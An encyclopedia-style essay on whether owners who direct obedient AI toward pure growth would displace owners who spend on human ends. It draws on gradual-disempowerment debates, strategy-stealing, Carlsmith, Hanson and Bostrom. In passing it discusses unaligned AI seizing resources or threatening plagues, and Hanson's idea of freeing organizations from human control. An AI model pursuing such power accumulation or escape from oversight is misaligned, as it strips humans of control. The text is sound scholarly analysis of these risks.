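# Selection among the owners of obedient AI: whether growth maximizers displace human-centered principals

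## What is selected when every AI obeys its owner

Selection among AI owners is a hypothetical process in which wealth and influence shift, over years or decades, from people, firms and states that spend part of the proceeds from their AI systems on human purposes to those that tell their systems to maximize growth. Most research on the dangers of AI concerns systems that disobey or deceive their operators. This process could occur even if engineers had solved both problems, so it bears on whether obedient AI would be enough to keep an economy working for human ends.

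Suppose two people each own a billion dollars' worth of data centers, factories and company shares, and each has a copy of the same AI manage them, earning 10 percent a year. One of them, the spender, tells her AI to pay out half of each year's return for human ends, such as a comfortable household, a hospital and an orchestra. The other, the reinvestor, tells his AI to put the whole return back into growth. Her wealth grows by 5 percent a year and his by 10. Her share of their combined wealth falls from half at the start to about 39 percent after ten years, about 20 percent after thirty and about 9 percent after fifty.

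Both AIs carried out their orders throughout. Both owners could have stopped their systems on any day, but neither had a reason to. The reinvestor took nothing from the spender. After thirty years the spender owns more than four times what she began with and gives more than four times as much to her hospital and her orchestra, but she no longer owns half of the total.

The result depends on the owner spending half of the return, which is a large amount. An owner who spent one percent of the return would still hold about 49 percent of the combined wealth after fifty years. The strength of selection therefore depends on how much human ends cost relative to what the AI earns.

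### The terms

A principal, or owner, is the person, firm or state whose instructions an AI carries out. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, whether or not the principal wants something good.

*Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper in welfare economics, formalizes a related idea. Every AI delegate $d$ has a principal $\pi(d)$, and the divergence $D(d) = U_d - W_{\pi(d)}$ is the gap between the objective the delegate pursues and its principal's welfare. When one AI passes work to another, the divergences along the chain add up. Because divergence is measured against the principal's welfare, an AI that faithfully carried out a self-destructive order would have a large divergence and still count as intent-aligned. Even if the divergence were zero for every AI, the spender and the reinvestor would still give different orders, because $W$ is her welfare in one case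 and his in the other, and their fortunes would still drift apart.

A human-centered principal uses a lasting part of the proceeds for human ends such as consumption, care, leisure or culture. A growth-maximizing principal tells its AI to expand wealth or power as fast as possible and reinvests the proceeds. The reinvestment rate is the fraction of an owner's return that goes back into growth. In the example, the spender reinvests half of her return and the reinvestor reinvests everything. The growth gap is the difference between the yearly growth rates of two owners' wealth, which is five percentage points in the example. An owner's share is that owner's fraction of total wealth or power. The spender's share falls even though her wealth rises every year.

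Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types grow or survive more than others. It doesn't require anyone to die, go bankrupt or change their mind. If the reinvestor persuaded the spender to live as he does, the population would also change, but not through selection.

Work on AI and evolution more often treats the AIs as the population under selection. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) models AIs that care about humans to different degrees and compete for humans as partners. Competition leads AIs to offer humans more for what they supply, but the value of human cooperation falls to zero once the AIs no longer depend on it, however many AIs are competing. In the scenario the paper works through, selection among AI variants ends the partnership sooner than a fixed set of variants would. If every AI is perfectly obedient,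 the AIs no longer vary in how much they care about humans. Their instructions vary instead, so selection acts on the owners who give them.

### Gradual disempowerment, and why loyal AI might prevent it

The idea of selection among owners grew out of a broader argument. In *Position*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Kulveit et al. (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions by degrees, without a coup or a coordinated power grab by machines. They call this gradual disempowerment. They reason that economies, states and cultures have served people's interests because they could not run without people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content. If machines come to do the work better and more cheaply, that reason disappears, and growth no longer has to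 benefit anyone in particular. Losses in one domain then lead to losses in the others, because economic power shapes politics and culture, which in turn alter economic behavior. Kulveit et al. think the outcome could be effectively irreversible.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of the paper, defended the thesis in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin. In its strong form, the thesis holds even if every AI does exactly what its operators tell it to do.

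*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, objects to that strong form. The critic accepts that people will stop earning wages and that most of them may lose a great deal. But he argues that capital will still have human owners, and a superhuman AI can invest on their behalf. If AIs earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to humans. If their AIs are aligned, the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies can also get truthful advice about where events are heading. He doubts that they would then compete so hard that they all lose power, because they are few, they deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them reach agreements. At worst, he suggests, they could stay in a bunker while their AIs fight, and afterwards take charge of whatever the AIs had won. He guesses that all humans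 losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He asks defenders of the thesis to estimate how strong the selection pressure to "compete viciously" is, compared with leaders' selfish reasons for keeping control.

The replies in the *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* discussion answer only part of this. One co-author of the paper offered the British monarchy as an example of formal power without real power. The tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent, while medieval kings had a large say in both. Another commenter pointed out that kings did not lose this power gently. Charles I was executed, Parliament's supporters drove out James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. The history shows that title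 and control can separate, but it gives little support to the idea that control slips away unnoticed, which is the part the critic doubts.

A second co-author described a bargain that a leader might knowingly accept, in which the leader gets wealth and power for a hundred years and the AI then does as it pleases with the estate. The more people accept, the harder it becomes for others to refuse, because an owner needs power in the short term to still have it in the long term. The critic replied that this story tacitly assumes misalignment, since the leader could instead leave the estate to an AI that shares the leader's aims.

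Selection among owners is another possible answer, and it accepts nearly all of the critic's premises. The leaders keep full control of loyal AIs, receive honest advice, and make no blunders. Some of them keep using part of their proceeds for human ends, and those who do not come to hold a growing share of the total. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that those that do not make power accumulation a priority are likely to lose influence to those that do, even if the system is aligned. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares the situation to monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a human city. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue earnestly for them, while other people and organizations in the city pursue their own growth and security. The representatives may be perfectly faithful, but that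 does not slow the city's growth.

Honest advice does not solve the problem either. A truthful AI can tell the spender that her share is falling and why, but she still has to choose between funding the hospital and keeping her share unless the reinvestors agree to limit their own growth. The critic's argument therefore depends on confidence that a small number of leaders will cooperate.

Still, this answer leaves human beings at the top, so it does not support the thesis that humanity as a whole loses its influence. The critic already agrees that the economics points towards heavy concentration of wealth among a few people. Selection adds the prediction that these will be the people least inclined to spend on anything but further growth.

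### Five conditions

The story of two owners describes a whole economy only if five conditions hold, and different evidence bears on each.

Selection requires owners to give their AIs different instructions. If all owners spend the same fraction of their returns, large or small, their shares do not change. The critic's few dozen leaders could be so alike that selection would have little effect, though a single exception might be enough. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, one AI with some resources and too little care for humans suffices to push the human share down to a certain low level in finite time. That theorem is about AIs, not their owners, so applying it to one determined reinvestor among many spenders is only an analogy. The direct evidence is records of what rich families, foundations and firms do with their returns today. These owners still depend on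 workers, so the records show how much owners vary now but can only suggest how much they would vary later.

The differences must also last, because after three years the spender in the example still holds more than 46 percent. Heirs, bad investments, gifts or seizure can break up a reinvestor's fortune before compounding matters much. Such losses are called dissipation, and longer lives could slow them. The critic says that cultures often change because the older generation dies off, and that this may stop happening. A commenter answered that old people's influence mostly fades well before death, as they leave work and lose touch. Histories of fortunes and firms can show how long a habit of reinvesting survives its founder.

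Simulations can test whether an instruction survives once AI agents carry it on without the founder. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) assumes that humans write the agents' initial preferences into constitutions and that these preferences then evolve by natural selection. It uses evolutionary game theory to study which preferences keep the agents caring for humans. Its simulations start with uniform populations, such as all altruists, and let them drift.

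To displace human-centered owners, reinvestors must grow faster, and in a way that those owners cannot copy without giving up human ends. The opposing claim is the strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that any way of gaining long-run influence open to one party is open to others of similar size, whatever their goals. The critic sketches how an owner might do this: invest everything, have no children because they cost money, live on as a computer upload if necessary, and spend the fortune at the end on whatever is best. Such an owner keeps pace with the reinvestor, but only by postponing every human end for as long as the competition lasts. The owner could still build a park a century later, but could not go back to care for a dying parent. Most of the evidence here is mathematical: growth calculations, theorems about which investors keep their place in a market, and models of saving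 now and spending later. The results are exact, but only as good as their assumptions about returns and markets.

Some owners' wealth can also grow faster for reasons unrelated to their values. One commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, three of the leading AI developers. The wealth of insiders who could invest would grow faster than that of outsiders, even if both groups spent the same fraction on human ends. Selection would then favor owners with access to these investments, who might be no less human-centered than the rest.

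For the reinvestor to displace the spender, influence must depend on share of wealth and not on the absolute amount. After fifty years the spender has more than eleven times her original wealth. If all she wants is a good hospital and a good orchestra, the reinvestor's larger fortune takes nothing from her. Share matters for positional goods such as rank, prime land and political influence, whose value to their holder depends on having more than others. The critic gives an extreme case in which people vote on how to use the resources of other stars. A minority that cares about the outcome would lose the vote, and no investment strategy can turn it into a majority. For peacetime, the relevant evidence is calculations of what a small share of a very large economy can buy. For conflict, it is the history of war and rivalry between states, since an army's strength matters only relative to its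 opponent's.

Finally, the process continues only if no authority interrupts it. The critic expects that governments could tax the income of AIs at more than 50 percent and regulate the small number of large AI companies. He also sketches a scheme in which the state hands out money from AI taxes, requires everyone to invest it, and lets people draw only the interest. The scheme would protect a basic income but not anyone's share, because a person who draws all the interest every year reinvests nothing and falls behind everyone who reinvests anything.

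A co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper objected that property rights and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so more depends on the state once wages are gone. The critic answered that everything already depends on it. The best evidence on who is right is the history of taxation and redistribution, especially cases in which majorities tried to restrain the richest people in their country. That history is much weaker evidence about states that own AI. No higher authority can tax the United States and China, so only an agreement between them could slow whichever grows faster. The second co-author observed that even two governments that both want an agreement have to settle how to divide the gains from cooperating, and that there is usually no clearly correct way to do it.

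## The argument that human-centered owners can copy growth maximizers

The simplest argument that human-centered owners will keep their place is that they can do whatever growth maximizers do. If a growth maximizer's AI works out that chip factories pay better than farmland, a human-centered owner's AI can work it out too. The core math comes from Jessica Taylor, an AI alignment researcher who was thinking about people competing with hostile AIs.

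Suppose people control 99 percent of the world's resources and an AI with alien goals controls 1 percent. Even if the people don't know the best way to gain power, they can split into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI has, and have every group do what the AI does. The hundred parties are then alike in every way that affects the outcome, so each can expect a hundredth of the total, and people as a whole can expect 99 percent.

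Taylor proves a version of this in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Each of $n$ players chooses an action, and player $i$ receives a share $s_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_n)$ that depends on everyone's actions and on an unknown fact $x$. Shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric, so if two players swap actions, they swap shares and nothing else changes. A coalition with at least a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is a whole number above 1, can secure an expected share of at least $(k-1)/k$ whatever $x$ is, provided it knows the others' strategy. To do so, it forms $k-1$ blocks, each as large as the opposing group, and each block independently draws its actions from the opponents' strategy. By symmetry, each block expects the same share as the opponents, so the opponents can expect at most $1/k$. Setting $k = 100$ gives the case of 99 against 1.

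Spying does not invalidate the proof. A small group may learn a large group's secrets more easily than the reverse, but here each block only has to keep secrets among its own members, who are no more numerous than its opponents.

However, a commenter on the post pointed out that in some games, a coalition of just under two-thirds of the players cannot get more than half the total. A coalition with less than half of the players has no meaningful guarantee. Taylor shows why with a game in which the players who name the most popular option split everything. A majority can secretly agree on one option out of a thousand, picked at random. Each outsider then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing it, so the majority takes nearly the whole prize.

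Timing therefore matters for owners. If each player stands for an equal slice of wealth, the spender from the earlier example begins with exactly half and could secure half by copying the reinvestor. If she spends for thirty years first, her share falls to about a fifth, and in some symmetric games a fifth secures almost nothing.

### Flexible influence

Taylor also saw a difficulty with copying. The best way to gain resources depends on one's situation, so a rival's plan to drill for oil under his own land is useless to someone with no oil. A coalition has to copy the rival's way of turning a situation into a plan, and Taylor left open how anyone could infer that from the rival's behavior.

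Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, identified the premise that the argument needs, the strategy-stealing assumption. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, an Alignment Forum post (paulfchristiano, 2019), he described a contest between humans and an unaligned AI in which the humans can match the AI by winning flexible influence, meaning influence whose holders can decide later how to use it. People need that flexibility because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that wants only paperclips already knows.

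The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. Christiano explained in the comments that an aligned AI would find its strategy by running the same kind of search that its rival ran, rather than by watching and imitating the rival. This eases Taylor's difficulty, because each owner's AI searches from that owner's position.

Christiano thinks that our choices hardly affect what the universe has to offer, which depends on facts about distant stars. They mainly affect whose preferences carry weight, which depends largely on resources. An aligned AI can gather resources just as an unaligned one would, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead." He allows for exceptions, such as a strategy of working mainly with people who share your values. That strategy works better the more common those values are, so a majority can copy it from a minority but not the reverse. He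 concludes that the assumption that strategies can be copied isn't strictly true, but is a good enough approximation to act on while looking for cases where it fails.

### Which failures obedient AI removes

Christiano lists eleven such places and considers AI alignment the most important. If every smart AI ended up wanting paperclips, building one would be a good plan only for someone who wanted paperclips. Obedient AI removes this failure, along with one he added in the comments, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they think doing so is a good idea.

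The others still apply, but several change when the rival is a human owner with an obedient AI. In Christiano's version of human fragility, an AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on, and people have no equivalent threat. Two human owners who both want to live are both vulnerable to such threats. But the things they own and love are not equally vulnerable, since a plague would kill the patients in the spender's hospital and leave the reinvestor's factories running.

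Manipulation works in a similar way. If an AI serves whatever its owner wants, an attacker can change what the owner wants instead of tampering with the AI. Owners could defend themselves by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions. A reinvestor would lose little by doing this, but a spender whose goals are friendship and culture would lose much of what she was trying to protect.

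It may also be easier to persuade people to adopt some goals than others. Christiano imagines a world in which a simple ideology, such as maximizing the complexity of the universe, wins converts more easily than subtle values do, so people with subtle values cannot copy the tactic. He ranks this above physical fragility because it can happen before powerful AI exists. Growing as fast as possible is also a very simple goal, and owners converted to it would add to the number of growth maximizers, though not through selection.

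Values also drift between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with specific wishes for the future had no good way to enforce them on his descendants. Christiano worries about this roughly ten times less than about other kinds of drift, partly because we would not have our own values if earlier generations had not given way. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within sixty years, after which handing control to the next generation would be optional. Both the spender and the reinvestor could then leave standing orders to an obedient AI, though the reinvestor's orders are easier to write. Lukas Finnveden observed in a comment that only some values require living people to work out what the resources should eventually go to.

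Simple goals also make cooperation easier. Owners who can state exactly what they want can merge their holdings behind an agreed compromise, while owners who want to keep their options open must first work out how to govern what they jointly produce. Christiano thinks lotteries, equal division of the proceeds and votes would mostly solve this. He is also not very worried about the related danger that institutions with easily measured goals will outgrow the people they serve. He argues that a company of 10,000 people is powerful mainly because it is allied with its employees and shareholders and pays them. AI that replaced the employees would remove half of that alliance.

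Threats are a harder objection to dismiss. Suppose 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another, and the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority can't copy the threat, because most of what it would destroy is its own. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this is. Owners who don't mind a small risk of catastrophe have a milder form of the same advantage, because they can use profitable methods that careful owners avoid. Finnveden traced both problems to Taylor's assumption that shares always add up to the same total. If the total can shrink, a small group also has little reason to contribute to common protection and benefits from it anyway. Obedience doesn't prevent threats, because an obedient AI will carry out its owner's threat as faithfully as any other order.

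One failure on the list concerns spending. It affects human-centered owners most directly, and its size depends on how and when they spend.

### Plans that the owner does not understand

Copying might also fail because an obedient AI is limited by the human it obeys. Wei Dai made this argument in the comments on Christiano's essay. In Christiano's scheme, a safe AI is corrigible, meaning that it lets its user correct it and respects the user's short-term preferences. People make many mistakes about what will serve them in the long run, and an AI that defers to those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a distant goal with superhuman planning. People also cannot ask for a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

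Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant an order to make money while keeping the owner in control of the company and its profits, or to acquire influence that the owner could use later, rather than something like "start a car company." Dai objected that Christiano's earlier writing used much narrower examples, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday or fixing a bug. Dai suspected that Christiano used the phrase narrowly when arguing that the AI would be safe and broadly when arguing that it would be competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples belonged to a step in training. The deployed AI would learn from an even smarter AI whose judgment of which resources matter would reflect everything the unaligned rivals knew. At worst, if the deployed AI understood nothing about its user, it should look for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals.

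Dai then gave the example of someone playing chess against a superhuman program. The player may know that the program is taking the better squares, but this doesn't help him unless he lets a program of his own choose every move, playing only to win. Christiano, short of time, did not pursue the example.

An owner of obedient AI could accept Dai's point and let the AI make the decisions. The reinvestor already does this, and the spender could let her AI make all the investment decisions while she decides what to do with the income. This works if her values concern only how the money is spent. If she also cares how it is earned, because she wants to keep human staff or refuses to sell weapons, she has to restrict her AI, which then has fewer options than his. Christiano grants that strong preferences about how to acquire resources probably do break the assumption, unless a majority can agree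 to crush anyone unscrupulous.

### Rivals who want growth for its own sake

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished rivals the spender could settle with from rivals she could not. In some contests every party ends up worse off than it needed to be. Two states in an arms race would both prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Parties racing to colonize space might use up enormous resources to arrive first, though all would rather go slower. Because no party wants the waste, agreement can in principle solve such contests, and Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology will make agreements easier to keep.

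Carlsmith imagines rivals that value growing and consuming resources as ends in themselves. He first called them "locusts" and later suggested "power maximizers" as a less loaded name. An AI that wants paperclips needs leftover matter to make them from, so it would sign a treaty against burning a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. A power maximizer would refuse that treaty and burn the galaxy. It would also refuse an arms treaty, because it values having weapons.

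Two types of reinvestor might give their AIs identical orders for fifty years. The first wants a vast fortune because he plans to build something with it at the end. If a spender offered him a pact to limit growth so that both could enjoy more of the proceeds now, he might accept. The second wants the fortune to grow and has no further plan. He might agree to a truce that saved his factories from destruction, but he would gain nothing from a pact to slow growth.

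How much such a rival gains from being wasteful depends on physical facts that nobody knows yet. One reader of Carlsmith's argument put the chance that defense beats attack in space at about 80 percent. If it does, whoever reaches a region first could hold it by devoting a small part of its resources to defenses, and growth-only rivals could take little that others have claimed. On that estimate, ignoring those rivals would lose about a fifth of the future's value. The main counterargument is that the most efficient structures in space may be large, slow targets that take many resources to defend.

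Carlsmith lists other asymmetries that don't depend on exotic values. Some people will not lie, cheat or steal, while their competitors will. The most effective strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which count against it only for owners who object to them. An owner who doesn't care what his successors value need not spend resources on keeping them faithful to his own values. Agents who reflect less can also move faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. He also cautions that free societies' record of outperforming dictatorships covers about a century and only a few of the possible political systems.

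A questioner asked whether these asymmetries might just as easily hurt agents with bad values, who can also have scruples or something fragile to protect. Carlsmith conceded that his method was a little like cheating. He can choose a rival with any possible values to show that the assumption fails somewhere, but that rival may never actually arise. Growth-only owners are a special case, though, because people gain an edge when they come to value growth for itself after first wanting it for something else. Whether a world of such owners would still contain anything of value and whether governments could ban them are separate disputes.

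### Company A and company B

In an online discussion of gradual disempowerment, a defender of the thesis imagined two competing teams, A and B, each made up of humans and AIs. Every week, each team decides whether its humans should stay in charge, and the team with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make A as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same, on the condition that they are sure to stay in charge. The defender predicted that A would survive, but with its humans no longer in power.

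A skeptic asked why only one team should survive and proposed a different version. Company A wants AI systems descended from its own to hold power. Company B wants to maximize the resources that its humans can expect to control. Governments do nothing, and B is randomly placed anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead.

The skeptic argued that if alignment is solved, B's AI can seek power exactly as A's does, while leaving the eventual use of the resources to its humans and using a tiny fraction to keep them alive. B's chance of winning then stays close to a half. If alignment is not solved, B might spend a month on safety work that has a 50 percent chance of success. B would then be anywhere from four months behind to two months ahead, and would lead in a third of cases. The safety work would succeed in half of those, so B would win one time in six. The skeptic regarded that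 loss as a failure of alignment, and said the two of them disagreed about whether keeping humans in control is a one-time disadvantage or a permanent one.

The rewritten contest is easier for B, partly because a month's lead matters less than a weekly fight to the death, and partly because B's humans no longer insist on being sure. They now maximize an expected amount, so they will gamble with their own control if the odds are good. The defender had described such a gamble, in which an obedient AI truthfully tells its owners that it can build a successor with a 90 percent chance of being aligned, and that an aligned successor will win. Owners who accept get ahead, so Company B keeps up by accepting as often as its rivals do, each time risking the human control it is meant to preserve.

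The skeptic argued that keeping people alive is cheap, because feeding everyone costs about 1 percent of world output today and that share would fall as output grew. Another participant replied that letting people live as comfortably as they do now would take closer to all of today's output, although output would also be growing. He added that an investor choosing between a firm with one human and five AI workers and a firm with ten AI workers at the same monthly cost would choose the second. The skeptic did not dispute this. He was claiming only that a few humans could stay in control and cheaply keep the rest alive, and he did not think the typical person should find that reassuring.

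In the example of the two firms, employing human workers slows a firm's growth if machines can do the job for less. An owner could instead employ only machines and support people out of the profits. The firm would then be as efficient as its rival, but the support would lower the owner's reinvestment rate.

### The cost of using what one gathers

With obedient AI, the copying argument shows that a human-centered owner willing to use any method can gather resources about as well as a growth maximizer of the same size, as long as she leaves those resources alone. It doesn't show how far she falls behind by using them. In the last of the eleven failures he lists, Christiano roughly estimates that if an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources put everything into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI would end up with about 10 percent of the influence. He treats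 this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might win back by taxing savers. Dai thought this too glib, because people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term, and by then even a one-time loss could have deprived them of much of the universe's value.

Whether an owner loses share once or keeps losing it depends on how she spends. The spender's yearly payout began at $50 million and grew with her fortune, so her share fell to about 9 percent in fifty years. She could instead put $500 million into a fund that earns 10 percent and pays out the same $50 million every year, and let the other $500 million grow untouched. Her share would then fall toward a third and stay there. The hospital would never close, but its budget would not grow, even after the reinvestor's fortune had grown more than a hundredfold. Her share would keep falling only if she wanted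 her spending to rise with her wealth, or if doctors, land and musicians became more expensive as everyone around her got richer.

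## The argument that competition will erase human values

The copying argument assumes that an owner can hold back her spending for as long as the competition lasts. According to an older argument, long competition removes every trait that doesn't help its holder compete, including the wish to spend on human ends. The people who developed it were mostly thinking about distant descendants, digital minds or rival nations, so parts of it fail when the competitors are human owners of obedient AI.

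### Wealth as a buffer

The economist Robin Hanson gave one version in *This is the Dream Time* (2009). He starts by observing that average wealth has risen only because income has grown faster than population. Wealth protects people from the consequences of their mistakes. A farmer on the edge of starvation could starve if a mistaken belief ruins his harvest, whereas a rich person can hold strange beliefs, pay for medicine that does no good, have one child or none, and still live long and happily.

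Hanson thinks this cushion is temporary. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would multiply by about $10^{3000}$ in a million years, and the galaxy has only about $10^{70}$ atoms. Economic growth must therefore slow, but population growth might not. Rich nations have fewer children, but some groups within them, such as the Hutterites, a Christian sect, have many. "Unless strong central controls prevent it," such groups eventually outgrow the economy, and income per person falls back to near subsistence. Mistakes then have serious consequences again, and values that don't help people survive and reproduce die out. Hanson calls the present a dream time because so many people can act on such beliefs and values. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, he wrote that he had overlooked how fast cultures were changing from within, and had not thought much about how painful a return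 to strong selection might be.

Growth alone doesn't make owners of AI poor, because a larger fortune doesn't have to support more people. The spender from the earlier example is eleven times richer after fifty years, so no shortage forces her to close the orchestra. Even in an economy that had stopped growing, she could live on whatever income her property still yielded. She would become poor only if she divided the fortune among many heirs, lost it, or faced steep rises in the price of things she needs.

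Competition can also displace people who did not start out poor. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi of the Center for the Governance of AI gives the rise of farming as an example. Farms fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, yet over thousands of years foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Probably few people would have chosen this for humanity. The case resembles competition between owners of obedient AI, since both sides were human and their tools did what they wanted. But the farmers won largely by taking land, while the reinvestor in the earlier example took nothing from the spender.

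Assadi also explains why competition may look weaker today than it will later. Change is now so rapid that the institutions best suited to one level of technology don't have time to spread before the next arrives. If progress slows, they will have time to spread. Rapid change protects the spender less than it protects, for example, a country with an inefficient constitution, because reinvesting profits is an advantage at almost any level of technology.

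### Competitors that plan further ahead

In a later essay, *Long Views Are Coming*, Hanson predicted that competition would eventually lead those who learn to plan well for the distant future to dominate. Predators plan for the length of a chase, farmers for a year, and modern organizations for a few years at best. Small handicaps also matter more over time. *Long Views Are Competitive* gives the example of a firm with slightly higher costs than its rivals, which will almost certainly survive the next year but is much less likely to survive for decades.

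Hanson welcomes this prospect, because people who cared about the distant future would stop tolerating avoidable risks of extinction. If no culture can make ordinary people think that far ahead, he suggests freeing some organizations from tight human control, allowing them to reinvest all their assets, and letting selection favor those that plan best. He admits he is uneasy about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people, but he fears that otherwise nobody will look after the future.

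Such organizations would be growth maximizers by design. Obedient AI might make them unnecessary by giving every owner the same planning skill. Owners would then differ mainly in how long they were willing to wait. Selection for patience by itself removes only the human goals that cannot wait, because a very patient owner may still eventually want a hospital.

### The loss of consciousness and play

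In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) described two ways competition could remove what makes life worth living. Both involve uploads, which are minds copied from detailed scans of human brains and run on computers. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to buy arithmetic, language and even personal decisions from specialist programs than to do their own thinking. Those who keep their whole minds lose ground to the rest, and the economy ends up full of systems that are more intelligent than any person but not conscious. In the second, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on repetitive work, because jokes, art, love and games no longer help anyone compete.

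Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a way of showing off, the way the peacock's tail has. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves would not need mates. An auditor could also certify a mind's abilities using fewer resources than the mind would need to demonstrate them. Some displays are also worthless in themselves, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, in which rival chiefs destroyed vast amounts of their own wealth.

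Obedient AI blocks both of these routes because it separates the worker from the person the work is for. The spender's AI can be as narrow, tireless and unconscious as the reinvestor's, while the musicians she supports play all day.

Bostrom considers a similar reply, that people who value conscious and enjoyable lives would pay for them. He gives three reasons they might not. Stronger competitors could rob them by force or by persuading governments to pass unfair laws. Their own values could drift over the generations. And if a million people want there to be worthwhile lives in the distant future, each may leave the expense to the others, since one contribution makes almost no difference. The spender avoids this last problem when she pays for an orchestra she enjoys herself, but she might well underfund a cause that would flourish only after her death.

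Bostrom also distinguishes two ways a type of agent can be outcompeted. It can run out of resources and die out, or it can survive indefinitely, perhaps in undiminished numbers, with a shrinking share of the world's wealth. The spender is in the second situation. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because the winners would use up space, sunlight and matter that others could have put to better use. But he allows that agents without human values could do more good than harm if they enlarged the total by enough.

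Bostrom's remedy is to tax the efficient types and subsidize the others. A single country that did so would grow more slowly than its rivals, and a government that foresaw this might give up the policy before any rival overtook it. He concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, could sustain such a policy. It could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a widely shared moral code that enforced itself. He warns that a singleton also raises the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression.

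Assadi lists two alternatives to world government. States could coordinate without one, or defense could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. If competition is certain to decide the future unless one of these three comes about, the chance that it will decide is at least the chance that all three fail. For example, if world government, coordination, and defense each had an even chance of failing, given that the ones before it had failed, competition would have at least a one in eight chance of deciding the future. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that work in this tradition gives too little attention to social institutions, which can steer societies away from disaster as well as towards it.

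### What a good purpose costs

A thought experiment about colonizing space suggests that a competitor can keep a good purpose with almost no disadvantage. Two civilizations start spreading through space at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, and the other cares only about expanding. Both send out probes that copy themselves wherever they stop. Each probe has to carry an enormous amount of software, star maps and engineering knowledge, so an extra instruction to create happy societies once the expansion is over might add only a billionth to the stored data and slow the probe by a trillionth. By the time the pure expanders had traveled ten billion light-years, their rivals would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a difference far less important than the effects of meteorite strikes and the uneven spacing of stars.

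The argument that a tiny growth disadvantage wouldn't matter depends on expansion coming to an end. With unlimited space, even a disadvantage of one part in a trillion would eventually decide the contest. But galaxies recede faster the farther away they are, so colonists could reach only those within a few billion light-years. Wasting resources to expand faster also brings less benefit as unclaimed territory runs out.

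The trillionth is only the loss from carrying an instruction to spend later, not from the spending itself. An owner who waits also has to know when to stop saving. In the space example, that point comes when no unclaimed galaxies are left. Two owners in the same economy may never reach such a point, because the reinvestor can keep growing after the spender starts to spend.

### Keeping values the same

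The plan to wait also requires that whoever finally spends the money still wants what the original owner wanted. Some people therefore expect competition to keep changing which values are common. They stress, as Carlsmith also saw, that an agent that doesn't care what its successors value can adopt new designs sooner and copy itself more freely. Some countries lost control of their colonies but still shaped the world through them, because the colonies became so influential. And the governments that try hardest to control what their citizens say to one another have not become the most powerful.

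Competition also creates pressure in the other direction, because agents that do nothing to pass on their values leave few successors who share them. Defenders of coupling expect competition to produce a middle degree of faithfulness. The main counterargument is that digital minds can copy their goals without error, don't grow old, and can restore an earlier version of themselves if their goals begin to drift. One defender of coupling puts its probability at no less than 30 percent, which allows that it may well be false.

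The argument is much weaker when the competitors are owners whose AIs reliably obey. The reinvestor wants his own fortune to grow, so he too must check that each new AI won't take it. An owner who didn't mind who ended up with the fortune could skip these checks and grow faster, but few rich people are like that. The spender may still need stricter checks than the reinvestor, because her goals are harder to describe. If those checks lowered her growth from 10 percent a year to 9.9, and she spent nothing, her share would fall from half to about 49 percent in fifty years and to about 29 percent in a thousand. She or her heirs could change their minds about those goals much sooner.

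### Competition that produced cooperation

In a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge questioned the assumption that harsh competition destroys values. Plankton compete fiercely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet no single species has displaced the rest. One reason is frequency-dependent selection. When a species becomes very common, others gain more from evolving ways to counter it. Millidge compares this to politics, where people band together against anyone who is about to take over.

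Millidge argues that human values came from the same kind of competition that is predicted to erase them. A group whose members help each other can beat individuals who fight alone. Affection and friendship hold such groups together, while anger leads people to punish those who cheat. Ideals such as honor, charity and liberalism let larger societies work together. He doubts that values would do better under easy conditions, because without competition behavior drifts at random, and most of that drift produces nothing we would care about.

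According to Millidge, cooperation of this kind tends to evolve when the parties have roughly equal power, something to gain from each other, repeated dealings, and a memory of who cheated. They also need a limited ability to calculate, since a mind that could work out exactly when to cheat would have no use for a rule against cheating. AIs might not meet these conditions, because some might become far stronger than the rest, or several might merge into one and leave nobody to cooperate with.

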